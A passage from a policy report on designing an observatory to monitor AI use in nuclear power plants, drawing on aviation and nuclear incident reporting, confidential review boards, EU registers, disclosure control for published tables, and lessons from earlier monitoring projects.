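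The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

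NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends in a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced aviation staff, screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the power to fix the problem.
3. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
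4. They return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of having reported, and delete their own copy of those details.
5. After a final check of the coding, the anonymous record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

The strip can protect the reporter from a penalty. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years, and the reporter submitted the report within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation.

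By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and was usually getting over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but people often do. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could overlook in bad weather.

A nuclear observatory could copy most of this, but analysts handling a report about AI would have to find out the tool's name, version and task during the telephone call. Nobody can ask the reporter another question once NASA has returned the strip, and without those details the analysts could not link the event to other plants that use the same software.

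### Nuclear power: reports between governments

The nuclear industry calls its shared reports of events and lessons "operating experience." The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), which belongs to the participating countries. Each country has a national coordinator and decides which of its events might teach others something. The country, not individual engineers, then submits a report on each of these events through a web application.

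The IAEA's *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022) sets out nine fields for classifying an event, including the plant's status, the systems and components that failed, the cause, the nature of the error and the recovery. Countries can report near misses under a category for events that had no significant consequences but could have had them. They can also report failures in other industries if they hold lessons for nuclear plants, so a coordinator could already file a report about an AI failure at a chemical works.

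The coordinators then discuss recent events in person. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes the autumn 2025 meeting, where 35 participants from 23 countries and two international bodies heard more than 20 presentations and considered whether similar events could happen in their own countries. The agencies also publish periodic summaries of the lessons. According to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, countries submitted 246 reports in 2015–2017. That is about 82 a year, or roughly one for every five of the world's more than 400 reactors.

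This works well for spreading a well-understood lesson but poorly for noticing a new problem, because a country chooses, investigates and writes up an event only after somebody thinks it matters. An engineer's suspicion that an AI assistant has started to overlook reports would be unlikely to be written up.

### The OECD's monitor: reports from the news

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses software to find incidents in the news, so nobody has to report them. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority classification becomes the event's label. Another model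 writes the summary and merges duplicates. The OECD does not verify the articles and acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of incidents.

In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, but that total needs careful handling. The hazards include a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Norway's limits on new data centres. The methodology page gives the daily yield as around ten in one place and an average of 30 in another. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are also likely to create a duplicate entry. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly analyses how the share of coverage shifts between 14 themes, which a news monitor can measure. Near misses at nuclear plants rarely make the news, so a news monitor can't measure how often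 they happen.

The framework that Perset and colleagues published in March 2025 is more useful to a nuclear observatory than the monitor itself. They collected 88 questions from four existing schemes and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The AI system's name, its version, and the date are optional, which makes sense for members of the public, who may not know them. A nuclear observatory should make all three compulsory, as the framework allows, because a fault in one version matters most to the other plants running it.

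### Whether the nuclear systems can identify AI

None of the eight main reporting categories in the IRS manual is for AI. An event like the pump failure could go under deficiencies in operation, which include "inadequacies noticed in diagnostic systems", or under deficiencies in design, which include the interface between people and machines. AI fits more naturally in the separate field for causes. A founder should ask the national coordinators, who approved the manual, which cause code they would use for bad advice from an AI system, and press for a new code if their answers differ.

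The American scheme has a similar problem. The NRC's *Coding Scheme for Human Factors*, last updated in January 2006, sorts human performance problems in event and inspection reports into eight categories, such as training, procedures and reference documents, communication, and work planning, but none is named for AI. Three analysts might file mistakes like the pump engineer's under reference documents, the human–system interface and work practices, and searching for a single code would not find all three reports.

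It therefore remains unclear whether AI has contributed to any reported nuclear event. Anyone can look for American cases, because the NRC's *Event Notification Reports* offers yearly indexes and raw data to download. But a search for "AI" would miss reports that use another term, such as "machine learning", or only a product's name. It would also miss events where the person reporting did not know that AI was involved or did not think it worth mentioning, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that AI played no part. A better and very easy solution is to add the question "Did an AI system contribute to this event?" to the existing forms, with the answers yes, no and unknown. A large number of unknowns would be worth investigating.

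### What silence can show

Suppose that all 94 American reactors use an AI tool for a year and nobody reports an AI-related event. If events occur independently at an average rate of *r* per reactor per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−94*r*). This chance falls to 5 percent when 94*r* is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on *r*, the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no events, is 3/94, or about 0.03 per reactor per year. Across all 94 reactors, that rate would mean about three events a year.

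The calculation also assumes that people report every event. If they report only one in five, 94 reactor-years without a report provide only as much evidence as about 19 with full reporting, and the bound rises to about 0.16 events a year per reactor, or 15 a year across the country. One in five is an illustration, but it isn't especially pessimistic, because somebody has to notice the event, realise that AI played a part, and report it. If each of these happens 60 percent of the time, only 22 percent of events reach the observatory.

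Calculating the bound also requires adoption data, because reactors where nobody uses the tool add nothing to the evidence. If staff at only 20 of the 94 reactors use it, the bound is 3/20, or 0.15, with perfect reporting, and 0.75 with one event in five reported. Dividing by 94 because all the plants had been offered the tool would make it look almost five times safer than the evidence supports.

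Waiting for enough data to solve the problem would take decades. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 a year per reactor, the industry would need 3,000 reactor-years without an event. That would take 94 reactors 32 years if every event were reported, and about 160 years if only one in five were. No supplier will leave its software unchanged for that long. The formula is also unreliable when plants share a model, since one faulty update could cause events at 40 plants in the same week after years without any.

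If reporting is good and many plants use the tool, a record of no incidents so far means the tool probably is not causing noticeable events at most of them every year. That record cannot show that the tool is safe, or safer than the people or software it replaced.

### Signs that can be counted sooner

An observatory can learn faster from failures that happen every week than from rare accidents. If one in 100 AI summaries contains a serious error and a plant produces 500 summaries a week, a careful reviewer would find about five serious errors a week, while the plant might go decades without an accident.

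Overridden advice is easy to count if the software records whether staff accepted each recommendation, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 80 are wrong. In the first year staff reject 100, including 70 of the wrong ones. In the second they reject only 20, including 16 of the wrong ones. The assistant is no more reliable, and staff now accept 64 wrong recommendations instead of 10, yet the drop in rejections could be mistaken for an improvement. An expert has to check a random sample of the accepted advice to tell whether the assistant has improved or staff are missing more of its errors.

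Counts of errors caught at review are ambiguous in the same way, because a fall can mean better drafts or less careful reviewers. The observatory should ask for the number of documents reviewed and the hours spent reviewing them, as well as the number of errors caught. If errors caught and hours spent per document both fall by half, reviewers may be missing errors because they spend less time looking for them.

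Plants can detect unannounced model changes with a fixed set of perhaps 100 questions whose correct answers they know. Staff run the set every week and compare the results with the supplier's notices of new versions. A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed, so staff should first run the set several times in one day to learn the normal variation. A larger shift without a notice is a reason to telephone the supplier. If several plants see such a shift in the same week, the observatory should warn the others.

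Measuring the loss of manual skill requires a test without the tool, such as asking planners to rank 20 old fault reports by urgency and comparing their rankings with what later happened. The most important test comes before the tool is introduced. The Polish researchers could measure a decline only because they had results from before the AI, and a plant that has used an assistant for three years can no longer collect that baseline.

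These signs are useful because each one points to something a manager can correct now. None of them is itself harm, and nobody has yet shown how well they predict accidents in nuclear plants.

### Whether more reporting makes people less candid

Nuclear staff already write many reports. If engineers have to complete another long form each time a chatbot makes a mistake, they may stop reporting mistakes. If they expect an inquiry, they may describe mistakes so cautiously that nobody learns anything. The burden of reporting is also a concern in aviation. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which collects safety reports from charter airlines, received 2,079 in 2025, fewer than the year before. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes the fall as an encouraging sign of better safety, but says the foundation will check that "Reporting Fatigue" is not the cause.

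That caution is wise. When the foundation's figures were falling in summer 2025, it acknowledged that employees might be taking part less, and the trade publication AIN (2025) found this more likely because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA considered its own record numbers in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". One aviation body has therefore welcomed a fall in reports and another a rise. Either may be right, but the number of reports alone cannot show whether it is, so an observatory should never set a target to raise or lower that number.

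Aviation's experience suggests that people will accept the burden of reporting if it protects them and they can see that their reports are used. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives some 25 times as many. More flights and online forms must explain part of that growth, but people would hardly have sent in two million voluntary reports if they thought the reports would be used against them. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, so people who file reports can see that their accounts reach other crews.

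A nuclear observatory could publish a newsletter, but it could not protect people who report mistakes, because it has no power to waive penalties. Before asking staff to report that they had relied on a wrong answer from AI, it would need a written promise from the regulator, and preferably from employers too, not to penalize them. It could make reporting easier by asking plants to add a question about AI to the condition reports that staff already write. An engineer would tick a box, and an analyst from the observatory would phone her for the details.

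## Handling information that cannot be published

When an observatory analyst phones an engineer about a wrong answer from an AI assistant, the engineer may mention details that cannot go into a newsletter, such as how the supplier's software ranks documents or which accounts can open the plant's drawings. Such details will also come up in surveys and interviews. Staff who refuse to hear any secrets will miss some of the uses that matter most, but plants will stop talking to the observatory if it publishes everything. In Dudenhoeffer's survey, nuclear organisations saw the exposure of sensitive information as the biggest barrier to adopting AI, so many of them will want to know who can read their answers before they give any.

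### Commercial, security and safeguards secrets

Verma and Williams would ask people with proprietary applications to describe them in broad terms. That works for trade secrets, but a nuclear plant also has other kinds of information that cannot be published. Suppose an AI tool compares a plant's records of fuel movements with its inventory and flags any mismatch. An observatory could come across all of the following.

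| Kind of secret | In this example | Who can agree to release it | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | How the software matches the records | The supplier | Often within a few years, as competitors catch up |
| Security | Where the tool runs and who can change its settings | The plant and the national security regulator together | When staff have fixed the weakness; for a building's layout, perhaps never |
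| Safeguards | Quantities and locations of nuclear material | The government | No fixed date |

When a tool's details are commercial secrets, the observatory can publish what the tool does and withhold how it works. The supplier should have to explain what a competitor would gain from the withheld details and accept a date, perhaps three years away, when the observatory will either publish them or ask the supplier to justify again why they should stay secret. Some suppliers won't need this protection. Atomic Canyon, for example, released its FERMI search models openly.

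The supplier's consent is not enough to publish security details, because the plant and its neighbours would suffer from an attack. A supplier that wants publicity might announce a fact that weakens a customer's defences. Someone who knows how the plant protects itself has to decide whether to publish.

Safeguards data are the easiest to handle, because the observatory doesn't need them. Governments give the IAEA confidential accounts of how many kilograms of material are in each store, and the observatory should never collect these figures. To study AI adoption, it only needs to find out whether AI handles the accounts and whether the safeguards authority has examined the tool.

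Plants will sometimes give withheld information the wrong label. For example, a manager may label an embarrassing error rate a security matter, even though it would rarely help an attacker much. The observatory should therefore attach a label and a reason to each withheld field, not to a whole record. A plant could then withhold a server's location but still disclose that nobody checks the tool's output.

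### Why a complete public register could be a hazard

Most entries in a use record are harmless alone but can be dangerous in combination. If someone discovers a flaw in one version of an AI tool, a complete register would show which plants run that version, what they use it for and where staff have stopped checking it. The observatory's staff would search the register for this information to warn the plants, but an attacker could run the same search before they do.

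AI also makes it easier to combine scattered facts. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They describe how AI can find patterns in people's "digital exhaust", the traces left by their devices and activities, and so reveal the routines of individuals and whole organisations. They are especially worried about attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security through personal messages that only the recipient sees. A public list of the engineers who manage each plant's AI tools would show an attacker whom to target, so the observatory should publish no staff names or unusual job titles.

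The NTI report is mainly about nuclear weapons, and its findings are a range of expert opinions, not measurements of attacks. It supports the general point about combining data, but it can't show how much a register of power-plant software would increase the danger.

The IAEA is studying weaknesses in the AI tools themselves. Its project page, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025), lists manipulation of data during development or deployment, algorithms that are hard to inspect, and the need to protect training data. The agency approved the project in April 2025 to develop methods for finding and controlling such weaknesses. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to propose work, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, so an observatory that opened in 2027 might have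 to start without the results. It could still ask plants whether anyone has tested a tool for each weakness, and record only a yes or no, not the test report.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers often find flaws that a supplier has missed, but they can't examine a tool they have never heard of. Hiding facts that companies have already announced achieves nothing. Constellation's use of NIVA, for example, was in the launch coverage. A reasonable compromise is to publish two separate lists. One could describe tools and tasks without naming plants, and the other could identify plants that have agreed to be named, without giving versions or weaknesses. Only a few people would be able to match the two lists.

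### A design for the confidential review board

Verma and Williams describe the board in only one sentence, which says it would make recommendations and summarise trends in uses of AI that cannot be disclosed. The rest of the design described here is this report's proposal.

A board of nine would be enough: two nuclear engineers, two AI specialists, one expert each in security, safeguards and statistics, and two people affected by the results, such as a union safety representative and a resident of a town near a plant. The statistician would check whether readers could work out a secret from a table, even if the people who compiled it had not noticed. Nobody who works for an operator or an AI supplier, or owns shares in one, should have a vote. Verma and Williams warn that industries have often captured their regulators, and a board that meets in private would be easier to capture than most.

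Members need to pass two checks. First, the observatory should ask about their employers, clients and investments over the past five years and publish the answers. A government then has to clear them to read security information. Clearance is difficult for an international body because one country's clearance does not normally entitle its holder to read another country's secrets. A government could also use the process to exclude a critic. The observatory should publish how many nominees each government has refused, and have substitutes ready.

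Splitting the work is the practical answer to the clearance problem. A small panel in each country would read the security details, and the international board would read commercial secrets under confidentiality agreements. The national panels would send the board only counts and general findings, in a common format, so nobody would hold a complete international file that a thief could steal.

Even the national panels should see as little confidential information as possible. They could read sensitive documents at the plant or the regulator's office and take away only their conclusions. EU law on critical infrastructure similarly allows authorities to exchange confidential information only where necessary, and requires them to limit it to what is "relevant and proportionate" to the purpose, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829*.

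The board would release four things:

- private warnings to plants that use a faulty tool, sent immediately;
- an annual public summary of the withheld uses, with figures;
- recommendations that don't reveal where a problem occurred;
- a public index of withheld entries, giving each one a number, a type of secret and a date for review.

The summary should contain figures that a reader could later compare with the underlying entries. For example, an auditor can test the statement "For 14 of 40 withheld uses, no procedure requires a check before staff act on the output." A statement such as "Plants generally have adequate controls" is useless because nobody can tell what would make it false.

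Some material could go to a restricted audience instead of the public. The IAEA already does this with the tools and guidance from an earlier project, which interested research institutes can request through their national authority, according to the agency's article *Improving computer security anomaly detection techniques through coordinated research projects*. The board could release a detailed description of a recurring fault to researchers in the same way.

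Anyone should be able to challenge the board's decisions. An operator would have 30 days before publication to object to a specific sentence by explaining the harm it could do. Without an objection, the sentence would be published. A journalist could challenge a withheld entry by number, perhaps by showing that the information is already public. Two cleared reviewers not involved in the original decision would then re-examine the entry and publish the outcome. Members who disagree with a summary should be free to publish a dissent, which the board could check only for secrets.

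Members also need to know in advance what to do if they discover an immediate danger. Each plant's agreement should state that members will tell the plant first, then the regulator if the plant does not act within a fixed time. Some managers will refuse to take part on those terms. But if members promised silence and an accident followed, few plants or citizens would trust the observatory again.

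### Europe's national registers for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act already separates shared from national information. Companies must enter most high-risk AI systems in an EU database, much of which the public can read, but they must register safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, at national level instead.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this exception. It postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so companies have nothing to register until then. Systems already in use by that date remain outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also leaves supervision of AI in critical infrastructure to national authorities, even where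 it gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of similar systems in other fields.

The category is narrow. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a system counts only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is a "critical entity". A critical entity is an organisation that a government has designated under a 2022 European Union directive. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these organisations, according to the International Energy Agency's *Directive 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities*.

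The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists cameras that protect a site's perimeter as an example of a high-risk system. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include a tool that predicts maintenance needs, provided other safeguards work without it, and a forecasting tool whose errors could affect the stability of the grid. The Commission may have to reconsider the forecasting example, because the final amendment treats any system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

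Most AI in nuclear plants probably falls outside these rules. The 2022 directive allows governments to include a nuclear plant's electricity transmission equipment, but the European Union text "excludes the specifically nuclear elements", which other laws cover. A company might therefore have to register an AI camera system that guards a plant's switchyard, but not one that monitors the reactor. A lawyer could argue that once a government has designated the operator, the rules should cover all its safety-related AI. Even then, they would not cover document assistants and most other advisory tools, the kinds that plants use most.

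The draft guidelines also show how secrecy can make a register less complete. A critical entity does not have to tell its AI supplier that the government has designated it as critical. If it does not, the supplier, which normally has to register the system, may not know that the system is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald notes that the entity can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents. An observatory could avoid this gap by asking the plant to make the entry, since the plant knows that it has been designated and that it uses the system.

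National registers keep sensitive details close to the people who protect the infrastructure, and the national panels would do the same. But with separate registers, nobody sees the whole pattern. If one plant in each of five countries uses the same faulty model, each register contains a single unremarkable entry. The 2022 directive partly addresses this by requiring governments to tell the Commission how many critical entities they have identified. Nuclear panels could similarly report how many plants use each model, and the international board could add up the counts.

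Under the Act, a company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register the system and document its reasons. A plant that claims secrecy should likewise have to register the claim. The Commission wanted to end the registration of exempt systems, but *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the national governments kept it in a simpler form.

### Publishing counts without identifying an operator

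Removing names from a table doesn't make it anonymous. In this invented example, an observatory counts uses of AI in maintenance by country and reactor type. One operator runs all the boiling water reactors in country B, so readers can tell whose data that cell contains. Every other cell covers at least three operators.

| Country | Pressurised water | Boiling water | Heavy water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
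| A | 24 | 15 | 11 | 50 |
| B | 18 | 7 | 9 | 34 |
| C | 21 | 12 | 10 | 43 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 30 | 127 |

If a table cell covers only one operator and shows seven uses of AI, anyone who knows the industry can see that this operator reported seven. The disclosure would be much worse if the table counted tools that had failed a security test. Two operators in a cell are also too few, because each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Three is a sensible minimum, provided one of them doesn't account for nearly all the uses.

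Replacing the 7 with a dash doesn't help. A reader can take the other two figures from the row total, 34 − 18 − 9, and get 7 again. If the table had only row totals, hiding the 9 as well would solve the problem, because the reader would know only that the two hidden figures add up to 16. But this table has column totals too, and 34 − 15 − 12 is also 7. The staff therefore have to hide two cells in another row, such as country C's:

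| Country | Pressurised water | Boiling water | Heavy water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 15 | 11 | 50 |
| B | 18 | hidden | hidden | 34 |
| C | 21 | hidden | hidden | 43 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 30 | 127 |

The operator's figure could now be anything from 0 to 16, but to protect it the staff have also had to hide three harmless numbers.

The staff could merge categories instead. If they combine boiling water and heavy water reactors, the figures for countries A, B and C become 26, 16 and 22, and every cell covers at least three operators. Readers can still compare countries, but they can no longer compare these two reactor types, even in country A, where the original figures were safe. Someone studying a tool made only for boiling water reactors would lose a lot. Merging countries B and C would keep the reactor types separate, with 39, 19 and 19 uses for the two countries together,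 but a regulator in country B would lose the national figures. The staff should choose according to the question most readers need to answer, and do so before seeing which choice makes the results look better.

They also have to compare each new table with the old ones, because a change in a total can reveal one operator's answer. If one new operator joins and the others report the same uses as the year before, the increase in the total equals the new operator's answer.

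The rule of three would be restrictive in nuclear power because the industry has so few companies. France has more than 50 reactors but only one operator, EDF, so the observatory could not publish a French total without EDF's permission. It should ask for that permission, because EDF can waive its own commercial secrecy and a total for so many reactors would give an attacker very little help.

### Whether confidential summaries would shelter the industry

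The strongest reason to distrust the board is that the plants would supply the information, propose what to withhold, and benefit if bad news stayed private. An outsider who reads that most of the secret uses have proper checks cannot confirm it.

Industries try to influence which systems come under scrutiny. Eurelectric (2025), which represents Europe's electricity industry, asked the Commission in July to limit the high-risk category to AI with a direct effect on safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". The draft guidelines of May 2026 also took a narrow view. The lobbying may not have influenced them, and the industry's concern about unnecessary paperwork may be justified. But a narrow definition can keep a tool out of a register without anyone calling it secret, so operators shouldn't write the board's definitions.

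Published counts would answer part of the objection. Suppose the observatory has records of 200 uses of AI, of which 160 are public and 40 are withheld. Staff act on unchecked output in 24 of the public uses, or 15 percent. If the board also publishes the total for all 200, which is 44, readers can subtract and find that staff do so in 20 of the 40 withheld uses, or half. This would show that checking is worse in the withheld uses without identifying any one plant, because 40 uses are too many for that. If the two rates were similar, the suspicion that plants hide their worst uses would be weaker. The board should publish such counts as worldwide totals, since "one withheld entry" in a country with one plant would identify the plant.

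Audits could test whether the board's labels and counts are correct. If the board had withheld 120 entries, 12 of them without a good reason, a cleared auditor who examined 30 at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12. The auditor should come from outside the board and publish the number of mistakes, even if the details must stay secret.

Delayed publication would let everyone else check the board's summaries too. If the board released its 2027 commercial entries in 2030, readers could compare them with the 2027 summary to see whether it had been fair. The tools would be out of date by then, so the entries would be of little use to engineers, but members who know that outsiders will eventually read the evidence have a reason to write honest summaries. Delayed publication would not work for safeguards data, which the board would never hold, or for security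 details that remain dangerous, so audits matter most in those cases.

Neither readers nor auditors can find a use of AI that a plant never mentioned to the board. Confidentiality probably makes such omissions less common, because managers who can answer in private have less reason to leave things out. The observatory could test this by offering the private route to a random half of its sites in the first year and to the rest in the second. If the first group reported noticeably more uses in the first year, confidential reporting would be providing information that the observatory could not otherwise get.

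## Running the observatory and getting its findings acted on

If an observatory discovers that many plants rely on the same faulty model, someone with the power to act has to hear about it and respond. The founders therefore need a host institution that plant operators will talk to and outsiders will believe, funding that continues after the first grant ends, and an agreement on who must reply to a warning.

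### Choosing a host

Two of the candidates are industry bodies. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to evaluate plants and share lessons among them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded after Chernobyl, does similar work worldwide.

| Host | Access to data | Independence | Reach | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
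| University group | Whatever people volunteer | High, apart from its funders | A few countries at first | As long as its grants |
| IAEA | Whatever governments agree to share | Limited by its member states and its duty to promote nuclear energy | Nearly every country with reactors | High |
| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | Regulators, laboratories, some operators | Limited, because members choose and fund the projects | Mostly wealthy countries, without China | High for the agency, lower for any one project |
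| National regulator | Strongest, because it can compel licence holders | Depends on its legal protection from ministers and industry | One country | High |
| INPO | Very good, in confidence | Low, because operators fund it | Mainly the United States | High |
| WANO | Good, in confidence | Low, for the same reason | Most of the world's power plants | High |

No candidate is strong in every column. A regulator has the best access, but engineers will be reluctant to tell it that they skipped a check. Engineers have little to fear from a university group, but they also have no obligation to answer its questions.

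The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has already started something that resembles an observatory. Its *Joint Project on AI Platform for Nuclear Research and Education (AIxpertise)* describes a plan to collect data, compare algorithms on shared tests and train experts. The first phase was due to run from the second quarter of 2026 to the end of 2028. At a planning workshop in October 2025, the agency found strong interest in operators' suggestion that they share measurements from running power plants, protected by the project's legal agreement. A university group might need years to negotiate that kind of access.

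The second workshop of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's AIxpertise project drew 67 people from 45 organisations, according to *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* (2026). Speakers from the Canadian and American regulators and a German safety institute stressed transparency, validation and estimates of uncertainty. But the project is meant to help experts use AI, and its plan does not include counting who uses it or why. The participants also decide the budget, and they would probably be more willing to fund a test of algorithms than a study that might find their own engineers had stopped checking the results.

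The host should also be a different organisation from the one that has to act on the findings. If the Nuclear Energy Agency ran the observatory and received its warnings, the staff would be writing to their own colleagues. The best arrangement is probably a small independent office at a university, with written agreements for data from INPO, WANO and AIxpertise. Regulators could help pay for it without running it, as the American aviation regulator does with NASA's reporting system.

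### The industry bodies behind NIVA

NIVA, the AI assistant for American nuclear plants, is a good test of whether an industry body could do an observatory's job. INPO sponsors the project and EPRI manages it. According to Czeszumska, INPO leads the assistant that searches past events, EPRI leads the one for troubleshooting, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association, leads the one that answers questions about industry documents. INPO also keeps the industry's operating experience reports, which would include reports of NIVA's failures.

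Suppose NIVA, a tool that INPO sponsored, misses an old report and a pump fails. The plant reports the failure to INPO, whose analysts must then decide whether NIVA contributed to it. They may decide fairly, but outsiders could not check, because INPO keeps such reports confidential. A plant manager might also hesitate to criticise NIVA to INPO, because INPO evaluates the plant.

The project's oversight committee has similar ties. Constellation has a seat on it, contributes technical work and was an early user. PG&E, another member, runs Diablo Canyon, where Atomic Canyon had already installed its software. The supplier also has a large stake in the result. Axios reports that the company hopes to win more contracts at individual plants after NIVA, and that its chief executive called the launch "validation of us as a company and a platform". Each of those involved would lose something if an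 observatory found a fault, though there is no sign that any of them has hidden one.

The case for the arrangement is also strong. The three industry bodies control many of the documents that make NIVA useful, so an outsider could not have built it without their cooperation. They chose Atomic Canyon through a competition, and staff across the industry tried the assistants for six months before the launch. The industry can test one shared tool more thoroughly than a single plant could. Without an approved assistant, some engineers might have turned to public chatbots.

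The three bodies should therefore keep developing the tool but let others assess it. INPO could give the observatory counts of events in which NIVA played a part. Outside testers could give NIVA questions with known answers, including some where the most important report is hard to find, and publish the share it misses. Employees of the three bodies could correct factual mistakes in the results but should have no vote on the conclusions.

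### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Verma and Williams attribute it to too little organisational, financial and legal separation between the regulator and those who promote the technology. In the United States, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

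Companies have less reason to capture an observatory than a regulator, because it grants no licences, but they would find it easier. Constellation runs 21 of America's 94 reactors. If it stopped answering the survey, the observatory would lose its data on all of them, and staff might soften a finding to prevent this. The survey's terms should state from the start that the observatory will publish the names of companies that decline to take part, so that any refusal is public.

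Funders can apply the same pressure. Every grant agreement should guarantee the observatory's right to publish, and should give funders two weeks to point out factual errors but no power to delay publication. The observatory should also publish how much each funder pays. These rules should cover charities as well as companies, because an observatory that depends on grants from people worried about AI has a reason to find problems.

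Hiring is harder to regulate. The people who best understand AI in nuclear plants mostly work for operators and suppliers, and may hope to return to them. Verma and Williams want independent bodies to build up their own pool of people skilled in both AI and nuclear work, and point out that nobody has documented who has both skills now. It would be better to hire former industry staff, publish their past employers, and keep them away from findings about those employers for two or three years than to ban them, because a ban would leave the observatory without people who know how plants work.

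### The nanotechnology inventory

Two earlier monitoring efforts show how such a body can go wrong even if no outside interest takes control of it. The first began in 2005, when the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large charity, set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. Pew Charitable Trusts (2005) announced it as a two-year, $3 million project.

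Its best-known product was a public list of consumer goods, such as sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, that supposedly contained nanomaterials. Pew Charitable Trusts' *First-Ever Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory Accessible to Public* (2006) reported that the list had 212 products at launch, when the US government accepted an estimate of about 80. Staff found the products mainly by reading manufacturers' English-language websites, a cheap method that immediately gave people new information.

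The charity later left the field, and the Wilson Center took over the funding, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *New Case Study Explores Influence of PEN Efforts* (2013). Nobody collected data for the list in 2010 or 2011, but researchers and governments kept citing it. A team from Virginia Tech and the Wilson Center began rebuilding it in 2012 with funding from Virginia Tech, according to *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015).

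For eight years the inventory had mostly reflected how companies used the word "nano" in their marketing. The new team was the first to rate the evidence behind the entries systematically. Of the 1,259 products it assessed, 71 percent lacked enough information to support the claim that they contained nanomaterials, and only nine had strong support from several sources. The list also missed many products that belonged on it, such as phones, which contain chips with nanoscale parts that their makers rarely advertise.

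The inventory's totals may also overstate growth. By March 2015 it listed 1,814 products, up from 54 in 2005. But in 2009 and 2013 the total rose by exactly the number of products added, even though staff archived 107 and 288 products in those years because they had left the market or no longer claimed to use nanotechnology. An observatory would overstate the growth of AI in the same way if it never removed abandoned tools from its count.

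The team hoped that users would keep the new version accurate. In about a year and a half, 557 people asked for accounts, but only about ten from outside the team suggested a change. An AI observatory should expect similarly few suggestions and pay its own staff to check entries.

Ratings did not prevent misunderstandings either. In 2014 campaigners and journalists used the list to warn about nanoparticles in food. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *A Statement about the PEN Consumer Products Inventory and Titanium Dioxide* (2014) objected that all the products were in Category 5, the list's lowest level of confidence. Yet Vance and colleagues define Category 5 as products "that have been shown to contain nanomaterials" although the manufacturer does not advertise it. A journalist who read both definitions could not have known whether a Category 5 entry was doubtful or proven.

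The host, the Wilson Center, then largely shut down, although it had existed since 1968. In April 2025 it told its supporters that it was ending its planned programmes to comply with a presidential order (Wilson Center, 2025). High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order* reported that only five people would remain.

### AI Watch

The European Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018 to monitor the development, use and effects of AI in Europe. Unlike the nanotechnology project, it had public money, a permanent research organisation and a steering group of national governments. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) describes its first year. Staff at the Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote a working definition of AI, compared national strategies, estimated investment, and built an online map of companies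 and laboratories. They planned further work on robots, public services, skills and technical standards.

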